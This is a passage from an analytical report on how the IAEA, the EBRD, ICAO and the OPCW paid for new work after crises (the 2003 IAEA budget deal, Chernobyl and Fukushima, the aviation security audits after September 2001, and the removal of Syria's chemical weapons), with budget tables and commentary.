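Members finally made that exception in 2003. The co-chairs of a budget working group, which the Board's chair had set up in March, put together a package that covered much more than the regular budget. The Board approved it on 18 July, subject to approval by the General Conference in September. IAEA's *Report to the Board of Governors by the Co-Chairmen* (2003) gives the amounts, shown here in millions of dollars at 2003 prices.

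| Programme | 2003 | Requested for 2004 | Agreed for 2004 | Planned for 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | 89.3 | 108.5 | 100.4 | 108.7 |
| Nuclear techniques for development and the environment | 27.8 | 29.2 | 28.9 | 30.0 |
| Nuclear safety and security | 20.8 | 24.1 | 22.0 | 22.3 |
| All other programmes | 107.1 | 110.3 | 108.7 | 109.0 |
| Total | 245.0 | 272.1 | 260.0 | 270.1 |

The increase was $15.0 million in 2004, or 6.1%, rising to $25.1 million in 2007, or 10.2%. These figures are at 2003 prices, so they show real growth, and the agency adjusted for inflation separately. The steps for 2006 and 2007 still needed another Board decision.

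In 2004, members granted a little over half of the increase the secretariat had asked for. The bargaining mainly delayed the increase for verification, since the 2007 figure roughly matches what the secretariat had wanted three years earlier. Verification received 74% of the new money in 2004 and was to receive 77% by 2007. In 1996 the Board had heard that the new safeguards system would pay for itself. Seven years later, its members agreed to raise the regular budget for verification by 12.4% above inflation in one year and by 21.7% over four. New facilities and new member states account for some of that increase, so it doesn't show how far off the 1996 estimate was.

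Developing countries did not get an equal increase in the regular budget, but they got other things:

- Targets for the voluntary Technical Cooperation Fund stayed as agreed for 2003 and 2004. From 2005, negotiators would take growth in the regular budget into account when setting them.
- The agency suspended "assessed programme costs" for 2004. These were charges that countries receiving technical cooperation paid towards it.
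- The agency had been due to start phasing out shielding, the discount on safeguards costs for many developing countries, in January 2004. Members put this off to 2006 for one group and 2008 for the rest, and moved any G77 members in the first group into the second.
- Countries behind on their dues could spread repayment over ten years instead of five.
- The secretariat would look more actively for donors for technical cooperation projects that it had approved but could not fund.

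The largest payers got a review of whether safeguards could work more flexibly and cheaply. One member state still had reservations about parts of the deal.

### Which crisis brought the money

By 2003 there were at least four possible reasons for the IAEA's budget increase: the 1991 discoveries in Iraq, the attacks of September 2001, North Korea and Iran. When the IAEA announced the increase, ElBaradei cited none of them and said that verification had faced the greatest demand for resources and had for years been the most chronically underfunded programme. That explanation fits the record since 1991 well, although ElBaradei would have had good reason to describe the need as permanent if he wanted the increase to last.

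The September 2001 attacks had little direct effect on the regular budget. The nuclear security line rose by $279,000 in 2004, less than 2% of the new money. The attacks may also have made governments, above all the United States, more willing to pay for inspections, but the budget figures can't show that.

ElBaradei told the Board that North Korea was the most immediate and serious threat to the effort to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. But the IAEA's verification work there had stopped in December 2002, so North Korea was not adding to the agency's inspection costs. It could still have added to the political pressure for a stronger agency.

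Iran is a more likely source of extra work. ElBaradei had visited Tehran in July to press for answers to open safeguards questions and for Iran to sign an Additional Protocol, and he was to report to the Board in September. But the secretariat had already drafted its budget request when the working group began in March, so the visit can't have shaped it. The Iranian case may have helped the co-chairs during the negotiations, when they were trying to persuade members to accept any increase.

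Iraq affected the budget mainly through what followed the 1991 discoveries. The renewed inspections there shortly before the 2003 war did not raise members' dues, because the budget lists verification in Iraq under Security Council resolutions as extrabudgetary only. But the Additional Protocol, a direct result of the 1991 discoveries, gave the agency lasting work that budgets with zero real growth and American gifts had only partly funded. Most likely, the 1991 discoveries and the growth in nuclear material explain why verification needed so much more money, and the crises of 2001–2003 help to explain why members agreed to pay then. If so, members took about twelve years to agree to higher dues, and the first new money reached the regular budget in January 2004.

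## Nuclear safety after Chernobyl and Fukushima

Most of the increase that IAEA members granted in 2003 went to inspections. The agency also writes safety standards for nuclear power plants and sends experts to review a plant when its government asks. After the reactor accidents at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine in 1986 and Fukushima Daiichi in Japan in 2011, governments had a strong reason to spend more on that work, but both times they gave the agency new tasks and little new money. About €2 billion went to making the Chernobyl site safe, but it went through a development bank, and the main fund opened more than eleven years after the accident.

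### The IAEA after Chernobyl

Chernobyl's fourth reactor exploded on 26 April 1986. On 26 September, the IAEA's General Conference adopted two conventions. The first requires a state to notify other countries of an accident that could spread radiation across its borders, and the second sets out how states request and provide help after a nuclear accident. The notification convention came into force in October 1986 and the assistance convention in February 1987, which is very quick for treaties. It probably helped that they cost little and left each government in charge of its own reactors.

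Money for the agency's safety work was harder to get. The agency's regular budget was already held to zero real growth when the Chernobyl accident happened, and this limit lasted for the rest of the decade. The accident therefore did not raise the regular budget in real terms, and any extra money for safety within it had to come from other programmes. In 1993 GAO found that the agency was meeting its overall duties as a safety adviser but had been unable to carry out all of its additional safety activities or to fully review how safely power plants were operating.

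### Paying for the Chernobyl site

Within months of the Chernobyl accident, workers enclosed the wrecked reactor in a temporary shelter, often called the sarcophagus. The money to replace it came through the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development (EBRD), which governments founded in 1991 to help formerly communist countries. The bank has managed two large funds for nuclear safety. The Nuclear Safety Account was created in the early 1990s to make Soviet-designed reactors safer, and later paid for a storage facility for spent fuel from Chernobyl's other three reactors. The Chernobyl Shelter Fund paid for work at the site of the accident.

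The G7 governments, the European Commission and Ukraine announced the Chernobyl Shelter Fund at a summit in Denver in 1997, according to World Nuclear News' *EBRD concludes Chernobyl Shelter Fund after almost 24 years*. The European Bank for Reconstruction and Development (EBRD) opened the fund that September. Governments pledged money at conferences in 1997, 2000, 2005, 2011 and 2015. The bank applied its own procurement rules to the contracts and paid the contractors directly, so donors knew what their money was buying.

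Shortly before the new shelter was finished, the EBRD listed these as the largest donors to a plan that would cost €2.1 billion in total:

| Donor | € million | Share of total cost |
|---|---|---|
| EBRD, from its own resources | 498.0 | 24% |
| European Commission | 431.6 | 21% |
| United States | 329.5 | 16% |
| France | 114.9 | 5% |
| Germany | 106.1 | 5% |

Work on the site was slow. EBRD's *Transforming Chernobyl* dates the construction contract to 2007, ten years after the fund opened. The contractors were to build an arch 105 metres high beside the reactor and slide it over the old shelter. In 2011 they expected to finish in 2015. The arch was in position by late 2016, and Ukraine took it over in 2019, 33 years after the accident. By then it had cost €1.5 billion, and 45 countries and institutions had contributed, according to EBRD's *Keys handed over for Chernobyl New Safe Confinement*.

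Costs also rose. *New funds for € 1,5 billion Chernobyl shelter*, a 2011 article from the trade publisher KHL, put the project at €1.5 billion, and by 2015 the EBRD's estimate was €2.15 billion. If the earlier figure covered the whole plan, as seems likely, the cost had risen by more than 40%. By April 2011 the fund had received €864 million from 30 donors but was still about €600 million short, according to the EBRD factsheet *Chernobyl 25 years on* (2011). Pollution Solutions reported that governments met in Kyiv that month to raise more and that the bank offered at least €120 million. Four years later the gap was €615 million.

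World Nuclear News' *Chernobyl Shelter Fund gets $200 million funding boost* reports that the 2015 pledges left the fund €85 million short. About two-thirds of the money that narrowed the gap seems to have come from an extra €350 million that the governors of the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development promised in November 2014.

The fund's €2.1 billion, spread over almost 24 years, comes to about €87 million a year. The IAEA's regular budget for nuclear safety and security worldwide was €34.0 million in 2012.

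### The response to Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami struck Japan's east coast. Findlay (2016) writes in *Sustaining the Nuclear Watchdog with a Grand Budgetary Bargain* that the IAEA's seismic experts took 56 minutes to conclude that nuclear plants in the region might be damaged. The agency put its Incident and Emergency Centre into full response mode and staffed it around the clock for 54 days. About 200 people left their normal work to keep in touch with the Japanese authorities, advise other governments and coordinate offers of help. If the agency's workforce was about the same size as in 2014, they made up roughly one employee in thirteen.

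The IAEA had little authority of its own in a nuclear emergency. Its role was largely limited to passing on information that the affected country had validated (IAEA, 2012). Members now wanted it to analyze the facts and forecast how an accident might develop.

This became part of the Action Plan on Nuclear Safety, which the Board adopted in September 2011 and all 151 member states endorsed at the General Conference that month. The plan had 12 actions, some for governments and some for the agency. The actions for governments included checking their plants against extreme natural hazards, and countries with nuclear power plants were encouraged to host at least one IAEA review of operational safety within three years. The agency divided its share of the plan into 170 activities and about 650 tasks.

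The Action Plan did not come with an increase in dues. Findlay reports that work related to Fukushima used up all the uncommitted money in the 2012 safety and security budget and required a one-off transfer from other major programmes. The agency's documents support the claim about the transfer and make the claim about the uncommitted money plausible.

### Moving money between programmes

The IAEA was already preparing its 2012–2013 budget when the Fukushima accident happened. On 28 March 2011, 17 days after the earthquake, the director general proposed more money for the safety of nuclear installations and for waste and environmental safety. The IAEA's *Programme et budget de l'Agence 2012–2013* (2011) records a matching cut in administration, including travel. The agency also rearranged its nuclear power programme to give more weight to severe accidents and spent fuel.

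The first money from this transfer became available in January 2012, less than ten months after the accident, whereas safeguards had waited twelve years for higher dues. Moving money is quick because members do not have to agree on a larger total, and in this case the budget was still open. If the accident had happened a year later, the agency would have had to rearrange an approved budget.

The transfer was probably small. The agency's entire travel budget fell by only €1.4 million in 2012, although the cut in administration also covered other items. Members allowed €6.9 million of real growth that year, but the extra money for safety after Fukushima does not explain this growth because it was fully offset.

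Findlay's claim about uncommitted money is harder to check. The IAEA (2013) reports that it spent €16.2 million on the Action Plan between its start in late 2011 and the end of 2012. Of this, €7.5 million came from the regular budget of the safety and security programme, equal to about 22% of that programme's 2012 budget. Since salaries take up much of such a budget, €7.5 million could easily have been all the money managers were free to move. The €16.2 million also excludes the emergency response, because the agency started counting only after that operation closed.

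The agency's budget was even tighter in 2013. IAEA's *The Agency's Budget Update for 2013* (2012) kept the budget at zero real growth and left each major programme's share unchanged. The agency's usual method gave a 2.8% increase for prices, but the director general thought this impracticable during the financial crisis and capped parts of it, reducing the increase to 1.4%. On a budget of about €331 million, the difference was about €4.6 million, nearly half of what the agency planned to spend on the Action Plan that year.

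The plan for 2013 looked like this, in millions of euros:

| Programme | Regular budget | Voluntary contributions | No funding yet | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power and nuclear science | 1.73 | 0.77 | 1.75 | 4.25 |
| Nuclear techniques for development and the environment | 0.12 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| Nuclear safety and security | 3.24 | 0.74 | 0.52 | 4.50 |
| Administration | 1.20 | 0 | 0 | 1.20 |
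| Total | 6.29 | 1.51 | 2.30 | 10.10 |

The €6.29 million came from the agency's existing regular budget. The €1.20 million for administration was a share of existing overheads that the agency attributed to the plan, and the rest came from other projects, mostly within the same programmes. Some of the money may have paid for the same work as before, since the agency grouped new and existing activities into its Action Plan projects.

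The agency moved €2.4 million of other safety work out of the regular budget and onto its list of activities awaiting donors. This included €0.97 million for the safe operation of power plants, €0.65 million for safety regulation and training, and €0.28 million for protecting sites against hazards. The cut to site protection is surprising after a tsunami had wrecked a power plant, although the Action Plan projects may have covered some of the same work. Transfers like these let an organization respond to a crisis quickly, but they take money from its existing work.

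### Voluntary money and the safety share

By mid-2013, the IAEA had spent €20.3 million on its Action Plan. Voluntary contributions paid for 39% of this, with €6.2 million spent by the end of 2012 and €1.7 million in the first half of 2013. In the year to mid-2013, the agency also started about 20 new voluntarily funded projects worth about €11 million, some of which would run into 2014–2015 or beyond. At least seven of them served Fukushima Prefecture directly, for example by developing drones to map radiation there and advising on radioactive waste.

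Findlay says that nuclear safety and security took a larger percentage of the regular budget after both September 2001 and Fukushima. Their share rose from 8.5% of the regular budget in 2003 to 10.3% of the operational part in 2012, but it is unclear how much of this was due to Fukushima. If the agency had given all of its €1.4 million travel saving to safety, the share would have risen by only about 0.4 percentage points.

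The higher share held for at least a year, with safety and security again receiving 10.3% of the IAEA's appropriations in 2013, or €34.4 million. The agency named the Action Plan among its top priorities for 2014–2015, but it began preparing that budget by capping every programme at 95% of its 2013 level to find savings. After 2015 it planned to fold any remaining work into its departments' regular activities. Fukushima thus led to a few years of donations and a modest shift in priorities, part of which probably lasted.

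### Why the site drew more money

One reason is that a steel arch costs more than meetings, guidelines and expert visits. The IAEA could not have sensibly spent €2 billion on the Action Plan. Governments were also paying for much of the safety work at home, which the agency's figures leave out. But cost alone does not explain why donors helped fill a funding gap of hundreds of millions of euros at Chernobyl while €2.3 million of the IAEA's plan for 2013, or 23%, was still unfunded.

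Money is often easier to raise for something people can see. Much of the agency's safety work is nearly invisible. After tests and training workshops, for instance, 216 of its 428 national contact points for emergencies asked to correct a fax number, email address or other detail. Those corrections could matter a great deal in the next accident, but there is no opening ceremony for ministers to attend. Visibility wasn't essential, though, since the spent fuel store at Chernobyl had drawn €321 million from 17 donors by 2011 despite being far less famous than the arch.

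The store may have relied more heavily on the bank than the arch did. EBRD's *Chernobyl the next phase* puts the bank's own contribution to the arch and the store at €715 million. EBRD's *Chernobyl Shelter Fund* puts the arch's share at €480 million, which would leave about €235 million for the store. That is consistent with donors preferring visible works, but a single comparison can't prove that they do.

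Distance from Chernobyl explains less about who gave money. The European Commission, France and Germany together gave €653 million, and fallout had reached much of Europe. Yet the United States gave more than France and Germany combined, and Japan, Canada, Australia and Argentina also contributed. Fukushima is a better test, because the wreck was just as visible and South Korea, China and Russia were nearby, but governments did not set up a comparable international fund. I think wealth matters more than distance, since Japan could pay for its own clean-up and Ukraine, newly independent and much poorer, could not.

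A construction project also suits governments that want to limit their dues, because they can decide on each gift separately and stop giving once the building is finished. Safety reviews and emergency centres need money every year, so funding them properly means raising the regular budget.

Even the arch has needed continuing support. In 2020 the EBRD set up a new account to plan for Chernobyl's long-term safety. In February 2025 a drone struck the arch, opening a hole of 15 square metres and damaging about 200 square metres of its panels. The EBRD expected that emergency repairs could cost more than €100 million, and reported that the EU and the United Kingdom had pledged up to €31.7 million. Later contributions brought the account to just over €70 million. The EBRD's *Making Chornobyl safe* lists mostly European donors to the account and does not include the United States.

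## Earmarked gifts and aviation security audits after September 2001

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets standards for international air travel, began auditing aviation security in every member state and asked governments to pay for the audits through voluntary contributions. It relied on such contributions far more heavily than the IAEA did after Fukushima, when they paid for about two-fifths of the IAEA's safety work. ICAO published how much it requested, received and spent. It then took most of a decade to move the cost into its regular budget.

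### Why governments choose earmarked gifts

After a crisis, a government can make a gift on its own, whereas raising dues takes a vote and commits every member for years. Governments that don't want to pay have little reason to object to a gift, because it costs them nothing.

Earmarking also gives the donor more control than paying dues does. In 2004 the United States paid a quarter of ICAO's dues but had one vote out of 188 in its Assembly. A donor that earmarks a gift chooses the purpose and can ask for a report on how the organization spent the money.

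Earmarked gifts are quicker to arrange than dues and easier to defend to voters. A minister can announce money for safer airports while an attack is still in the news, and later point to what it bought. A slightly larger payment to an agency's general budget is harder to explain.

The UN system now receives about three times as much from earmarked gifts as from dues. In *Transforming International Institutions* (2023), the political scientist Erin Graham traces the rise of earmarking to changes in UN funding rules in the 1960s that let donors attach conditions to their gifts. These changes looked minor at the time, and donors began to use them on a large scale only around the 1990s. Graham is mainly concerned that earmarking moves decisions out of bodies where every member has a say and into agreements between the organization and individual donors.

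Conditions also cost money to administer. In *Earmarked Funding and the Control–Performance Trade-Off in International Development Organizations*, Mirko Heinzel, Ben Cormier and Bernhard Reinsberg (2023) found that World Bank projects with earmarked money cost more to supervise and performed worse, which they attribute to the extra reporting that donors require. Donors may also earmark money for harder projects, which would explain some of the pattern. At the end of 2009, ICAO held its donations for aviation security in eight separate accounts, and the smallest contained 19,000 Canadian dollars (CAD), according to ICAO.

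Defenders of earmarking answer that it brings in money members would never have approved as dues. If so, the alternative to an earmarked gift is no money at all, and some extra paperwork is acceptable. Critics reply that members find it easier to refuse higher dues when they expect a few donors to pay for the essential work anyway.

### From the attacks to the first audit

ICAO already had security standards for airports and airlines in 2001, but it had no mandatory audits to check whether governments followed them. In October 2001 its Assembly, in which every member state has a vote, told ICAO's smaller governing Council to consider creating a mandatory audit programme and to call a conference of ministers.

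The same session of the Assembly approved the budget that began in January 2002, according to ICAO's *Financial Statements for the Financial Period Ending 31 December 2002*. ICAO normally sets its budgets for three years at a time, so a new programme that was left out of that budget would have had to wait for higher dues until January 2005, more than three years after the attacks.

Delegates from 153 states met in Montreal on 19 and 20 February 2002 and endorsed a strategy built around regular, mandatory audits of every member. ICAO's Council approved the resulting Aviation Security Plan of Action on 14 June, nine months after the attacks. ICAO set up an audit unit in July and carried out its first audit, in Uganda, in November.

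ICAO could start this quickly partly because it already had a trust fund for aviation security. The fund held about $1.4 million at the beginning of 2002, so the agency did not have to set up a new account or wait for the first gift. Governments gave another $3.8 million during the year.

The plan had 13 projects, which also covered training, new standards, regional security officers and help for countries that failed their audits. It was to cost $17.1 million over 2002–2004. The average of $5.7 million a year was about 10% of the $56.7 million that members had approved for ICAO's regular programme in 2002. Before the plan was adopted, the aviation journalist Learmount reported that ICAO wanted voluntary contributions to cover about $15 million of the cost. By then, the United States had pledged $1 million and Canada $220,000.

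At the start of each audit, the state signed a memorandum of understanding and filled in a questionnaire. An ICAO staff member then led a team of auditors, most of them on short loan from other governments, which kept the cost down. ICAO (2003) reports that it had certified 60 auditors from 34 states by the end of 2002. ICAO couldn't force a government to fix the problems auditors found. As Learmount explained, it had to rely on the government's fear that other countries would restrict flights from its airports.

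By 31 July 2004 ICAO had carried out 45 audits and expected to reach 60 by the end of the year. ICAO's *Developments Since the 33rd Session of the Assembly* (2004) sets out a plan for about 40 more each year, which would cover every member by the end of 2007 if donors gave enough. ICAO later reported that it had completed this first cycle, and by 2010 a second was under way.

### Who gave and who did not

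ICAO wrote to its members in September 2002 and suggested a contribution from each, based on its scale of dues. It asked the United States for $3.85 million over three years and the smallest payers for $9,250 each. The requests resembled dues, but payment was voluntary. The IAEA does much the same with its targets for technical cooperation.

The total request was $15.4 million. By the end of July 2004, 53 of the 188 members had given $10.8 million, or 70%. This table, in millions of dollars, groups the figures that ICAO gives for each country:

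| Donor | Suggested | Given | Given as share of suggested | Share of all gifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 3.85 | 3.66 | 95% | 34% |
| Japan | 2.21 | 1.61 | 73% | 15% |
| France | 0.82 | 1.30 | 159% | 12% |
| United Kingdom | 0.82 | 0.71 | 87% | 7% |
| Italy | 0.57 | 0.57 | 99% | 5% |
| Germany | 1.18 | 0.49 | 42% | 5% |
| 47 other donors | 3.42 | 2.49 | 73% | 23% |
| 135 states that gave nothing | 2.54 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
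| Total | 15.42 | 10.83 | 70% | 100% |

A little over half of the shortfall came from states that gave nothing, including Spain, Russia, India and Brazil. The rest came from donors that gave less than ICAO had suggested, and of these Germany and Japan fell short by the most. Generous donors such as France and the Netherlands made up only part of the difference.

Ten of the donors, including Austria, Ireland, Portugal, Saudi Arabia, Turkey and Uganda, had given about 26% of their suggested three-year total. The first year's request was about the same share, so these countries probably paid the first time ICAO asked and then stopped. ICAO was still asking for the same work to continue, but the attacks were further in the past.

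### Five years of requests and receipts

All of this money was earmarked for aviation security. ICAO uses the word more narrowly, for gifts that donors tied to one part of the plan, such as a training programme, and it counts these separately. ICAO (2007) gives the following figures, in thousands of dollars:

| Year | Suggested | Given to the plan as a whole | Share of suggested | Given for one part of the plan | Spent | Balance at year-end |
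|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 3,936 | 3,337 | 84.8% | 474 | 1,049 | 4,406 |
| 2003 | 5,240 | 2,000 | 38.2% | 2,039 | 2,514 | 7,409 |
| 2004 | 6,240 | 3,381 | 54.2% | 620 | 4,348 | 7,684 |
| 2005 | 5,200 | 3,432 | 66.0% | 708 | 4,739 | 7,549 |
| 2006 | 5,300 | 2,612 | 49.3% | 956 | 4,162 | 7,253 |
| Total | 25,916 | 14,762 | 57.0% | 4,797 | 16,812 | |

Over the five years, ICAO received 57% of the amount it had suggested, or about 75% including gifts earmarked for particular parts of the plan. The fall in 2003 was smaller than it first appears, because donors gave more than four times as much in earmarked gifts as in 2002. Including these gifts, receipts in 2003 came to 77% of the suggested amount. Part of the shortfall therefore came from donors shifting towards gifts with tighter conditions.

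Including these gifts, donors gave an average of $3.9 million a year, about 7% of the regular programme in 2002. Giving was also uneven within each year. By June 2007 ICAO had received less than $526,000 of the $5.35 million it had suggested for that year.

### Why a surplus built up

Despite the shortfall in gifts, the plan had $7.4 million in the bank at the end of 2003, almost three times what it had spent that year. The main reason was that ICAO spent slowly. From 2002 to 2004 it spent $7.9 million, about half of what it had planned. In August 2004 it still expected to spend $7.1 million that year, but it spent only $4.3 million.

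Hiring was one cause of the delay. The 2003 schedule assumed that four audit team leaders would be available, but ICAO had only just advertised the jobs in August that year. It hired four people on short-term contracts to keep the audits going.

ICAO also wanted security officers in its regional offices. The Council let ICAO start looking for candidates before the gifts arrived, but it could not appoint anyone until it had the money. It spent nothing on these officers in 2002 and only $28,000 in 2003. By mid-2004 it had appointed officers in Bangkok, Cairo and Mexico City.

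Caution about hiring is sensible when an organization depends on gifts, because it may have to pay a new employee for years while a donor can stop giving at any time. But this caution leaves some of the money unspent. An organization with reliable dues could have hired earlier.

The audits suffered less than the rest of the plan because ICAO gave them priority. In August 2004 it expected to spend $4.3 million on them by the end of the year, slightly more than the $4.2 million originally budgeted. It expected to spend $0.2 million of the $1.2 million budgeted for its training centres, and $0.1 million of the $1.4 million budgeted for security work in air navigation. ICAO also couldn't do all the projects at once, because it had to audit a country before it could help correct the faults it found.

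Part of the surplus came from sources other than gifts. The trust fund's opening balance was $1.4 million, interest and similar income added $2.4 million over the five years, and in 2003 ICAO transferred $1.1 million from other funds. By the end of 2004 the plan had received about $15.6 million from all sources. If ICAO had spent at the planned rate, it would have had little or nothing left, so the surplus does not mean that donors had given enough.

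The surplus later helped keep the work going. In both 2005 and 2006, ICAO spent more than it received in gifts and covered the difference mostly from interest and savings. The Assembly had endorsed a need for $20 million in extrabudgetary money for 2005–2007, but ICAO reduced its requests to $15.85 million after counting its unspent money.

Holding so much cash exposed ICAO to changes in exchange rates. In 2009, its donated aviation security accounts lost about CAD 1.1 million this way, equal to almost a third of that year's gifts.

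### Moving the work into the regular budget

In 2001 the Assembly asked the Council to find more stable funding for aviation security. In 2004 the Council considered adding $3 million to the next budget, for 2005–2007, but concluded that this was "not feasible in the present budgetary circumstances". The regular budget would provide only about $2.2 million of the plan's cost over those years, and ICAO estimated that it needed $19.3 million from donors.

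That decision supports the defence of earmarking. Members would not add even $1 million a year to the regular budget, less than 2% of its 2002 level, but donors gave $7.7 million for the same work in 2005 and 2006 alone. The critics also have a case, because members could refuse more easily when donors were paying and the plan had over $7 million in reserve. Nobody can know what members would have done without the gifts, but even after an attack on that scale, they seem unlikely to have raised dues by anything close to the amount donors gave.

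In 2004 the Assembly called for ICAO to move the plan into the regular budget "progressively, and as soon as possible". The plan needed $17.9 million for 2008–2010. ICAO put $8.6 million of this, or 48%, into its regular budget and said the budget's limit allowed no more. It expected to have $4.7 million left over from earlier gifts and asked for another $4.6 million. Without that money, it would have to cut the work.

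ICAO's regular budget covered about two-thirds of the needs of the section that carried out the audits, compared with 15% for the section that helped countries improve their security. Audits are a continuing duty that covers every member, which makes them easier to justify as a shared cost. Help for particular countries is closer to the development aid that donors are used to funding themselves.

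The budget for 2011–2013, which the Assembly approved in 2010, took in the remaining CAD 5.7 million of the plan, according to ICAO's *Budget of the Organization 2011–2012–2013* (2010). The regular budget had therefore fully absorbed the plan by January 2011, more than nine years after the attacks. Higher dues for IAEA inspections had taken about twelve years after the discoveries in Iraq. Gifts had kept ICAO's work going in the meantime.

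Members had asked for the move in 2007, and in March 2009 the Council included greater attention to security in its instructions for the new budget. The move was therefore already on the agenda when a man tried to blow up an airliner on its way to Detroit on 25 December 2009. The 2010 Assembly responded with a declaration on aviation security, and this second crisis may have helped the move in its final stage.

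ICAO's budget for 2011–2013 was CAD 273.1 million, up 11.2% from the previous three years. In 2008–2010, ICAO had also received about CAD 25 million in voluntary contributions, not all of it for security. Counting that money, ICAO described the new budget as one of "no real growth". Dues rose by CAD 27.6 million, but most of the increase replaced those contributions, so ICAO could do little more than before.

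The change altered who paid. Before it, the 135 members that had given nothing by mid-2004 received the same audits as the donors. Under dues, every member paid according to the scale. The United States had provided about a third of the early gifts but paid a quarter of the dues, and France's share fell from 12% to about 5%. The large donors therefore had a financial reason to support the change, although they lost some control.

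### How the audits are funded now

The audits have been part of ICAO's core work in the regular budget since 2011. For 2011–2013, ICAO budgeted CAD 10.3 million for audit work run from headquarters, more than for any other security programme there. In its initial plans for those years, it requested no donations for the audits but CAD 4.8 million for other security work, mostly to help countries correct the problems that auditors had found.

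Countries continued to give, though. ICAO (2013) reports that between January 2011 and March 2013 Chile, Japan, Saudi Arabia, the United Kingdom and the United States gave $2.73 million for aviation security, probably in Canadian dollars. ICAO had carried over $4.05 million from the previous three years and spent $2.86 million, so it again had a surplus. Two-thirds of the spending went on helping countries meet the standards. The regular budget covered the basic audit programme, but ICAO still sought donations and seconded experts for a new version of the audits, which it calls the continuous monitoring approach.

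The audits continue, and in 2025 a task force worked on strengthening them, according to ICAO's *Annual Report 2025*. But the regular budget that funds them is under pressure. ICAO's *Budget of the Organization 2026–2027–2028* (2025) holds the underlying level of dues to zero nominal growth while assuming 3% inflation a year. ICAO estimates that inflation and smaller reserves reduced the budget's value by CAD 22.2 million, which new income only partly offset. Moving a programme into the regular budget protects it if donors lose interest, but also subjects it to limits on the whole budget.

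Members agreed to an additional 6% in dues for 2026–2028, worth CAD 18.9 million, for priorities that include safety and security. The increase is unusual because every member has to pay it but it does not recur. It will not count towards the starting point for the 2029–2031 budget.

ICAO has also created a Strategic Fund, which it hopes will raise CAD 10.5 million over the three years from governments willing to pay more than their dues. It can move this money between safety, security and other priorities, which it could not do with gifts to the 2002 plan. As in 2002, it suggests an amount for each government based on the scale of dues, and governments can ignore the suggestion.

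## Chemical weapons missions and attribution work in Syria

ICAO collected about $20 million in earmarked gifts for aviation security over the five years after September 2001. After a chemical attack in Syria in August 2013, governments gave roughly four times as much in under a year to remove the country's chemical weapons. Most of the money went through the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which enforces the Chemical Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans these weapons. Members paid for this work readily, but they fought over a much smaller sum five years later, when the OPCW began to name those responsible for attacks.

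### The appeal after Ghouta

On 21 August 2013, rockets filled with sarin, a nerve agent, hit Ghouta, a suburb of Damascus, and reportedly killed more than 1,000 people (Global Issues, *UN hails new era of cooperation over Syria’s chemical weapons stockpile*, 2025). Russia and the United States then backed a plan to destroy Syria's stockpile, and Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention on 14 September. On 27 September, 37 days after the attack, the OPCW's Executive Council set deadlines for the destruction and called for voluntary contributions. The UN Security Council backed the plan the same day in Resolution 2118.

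A state that owns chemical weapons is responsible for destroying them, but Syria was in a civil war. The OPCW's director-general, Ahmet Üzümcü, told members that the dues they had paid could not cover the work. By 16 October, 56 days after the attack, five governments had given about €7.3 million, according to the OPCW's *Request from the Director-General to States Parties for Voluntary Contributions* (2013). Üzümcü estimated that inspections would cost €3 million for the rest of 2013 and €4 million to €6 million in 2014, and he wanted dues to cover the 2014 costs. He could not yet estimate the cost of destroying the chemicals.

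The OPCW made it easy to donate. A donor could sign a ready-made agreement, use its own template or simply exchange letters. If the OPCW did not need all the money, the donor could take back its share of what was left or put it towards future dues.

### Three trust funds

The OPCW and the UN ran a joint mission in which each paid for its own staff and tasks. OPCW inspectors checked Syria's declaration and the destruction of its weapons, while the UN dealt with security, transport and contacts with the government and opposition groups. Each organization opened a trust fund. In November the OPCW's Executive Council asked for a third fund to pay companies to destroy chemicals outside Syria.

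The OPCW-UN Joint Mission published the amounts in January 2014 and updated them in July. The table gives them in millions of euros, with the UN fund converted from dollars at the rates used in the January and July documents.

| Fund | Paid by 31 January 2014 | Promised but unpaid on 31 January | Paid by 31 July 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN fund: transport, equipment, port fees | 5.1 | 6.5 | 5.9 |
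| OPCW fund: inspections | 6.6 | 2.1 | 6.5 |
| OPCW fund: destruction | 14.5 | 27.9 | 50.3 |
| Total | 26.2 | 36.5 | 62.6 |

The July factsheet puts the amount paid into the destruction fund at €48.3 million. But the contributions it lists add up to €50.3 million, and only the higher figure is consistent with its total including pledges.

Five months after the attack, governments had paid 42% of what they had given or promised. Six months later, their payments almost exactly matched that total, though partly by coincidence, because a few gifts were new and some donors had changed their plans. Japan, for example, had promised $9 million to the UN fund but paid it only $1 million, and seems to have sent most of the rest to the destruction fund.

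Early donors also gave more than the inspections needed. About €7 million of the €14.5 million listed for destruction in the January column had first gone to the inspection fund. Germany, the United Kingdom, the Netherlands and four other donors let the OPCW move their unspent money. Üzümcü later said in an interview (Arms Control Law, *Üzümcü*) that finance had never been a problem.

### Cash, ships and destruction services

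Several governments gave most of their help in kind. The table shows cash contributions to the three funds by 31 July 2014 and the main help given outside those funds.

| Donor | Cash, € million | Main help in kind |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | 14.0 | |
| European Union | 13.6 | Armoured vehicles, satellite images |
| Canada | 8.0 | Air transport |
| Germany | 5.0 | Disposal of about 370 tonnes of liquid waste |
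| Netherlands | 3.0 | Air transport |
| Italy | 3.0 | The port of Gioia Tauro, armoured ambulances |
| United States | 3.0 | The ship *Cape Ray*, trucks, packaging |
| United Kingdom | 2.3 | Naval escort, destruction of 200 tonnes of chemicals |
| Norway | 2.2 | Cargo ship, naval escort |
| Russia | 1.5 | Naval escort, trucks and tents for Syria |
| Denmark | 0.7 | Cargo ship, naval escort, air transport |
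| China | 0 | Naval escort, cameras and ambulances for Syria |
| Others | 6.4 | Various |
| Total | 62.6 | |

Danish and Norwegian ships carried the chemicals out of Syria. At Gioia Tauro, crews moved the most dangerous ones onto the *Cape Ray*, which neutralized them at sea by hydrolysis, a reaction with water. Canada gave another CAD 5 million outside the three funds for that operation. The Joint Mission did not put a value on the ships or escorts, so the operation cost more than €62.6 million, probably much more. The cash figures therefore understate what the United States and Denmark in particular contributed.

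The last declared chemicals left Syria on 23 June 2014, and the Joint Mission closed on 30 September. The donors had paid for a job with a clear end, like the Chernobyl arch, but this one took far less time.

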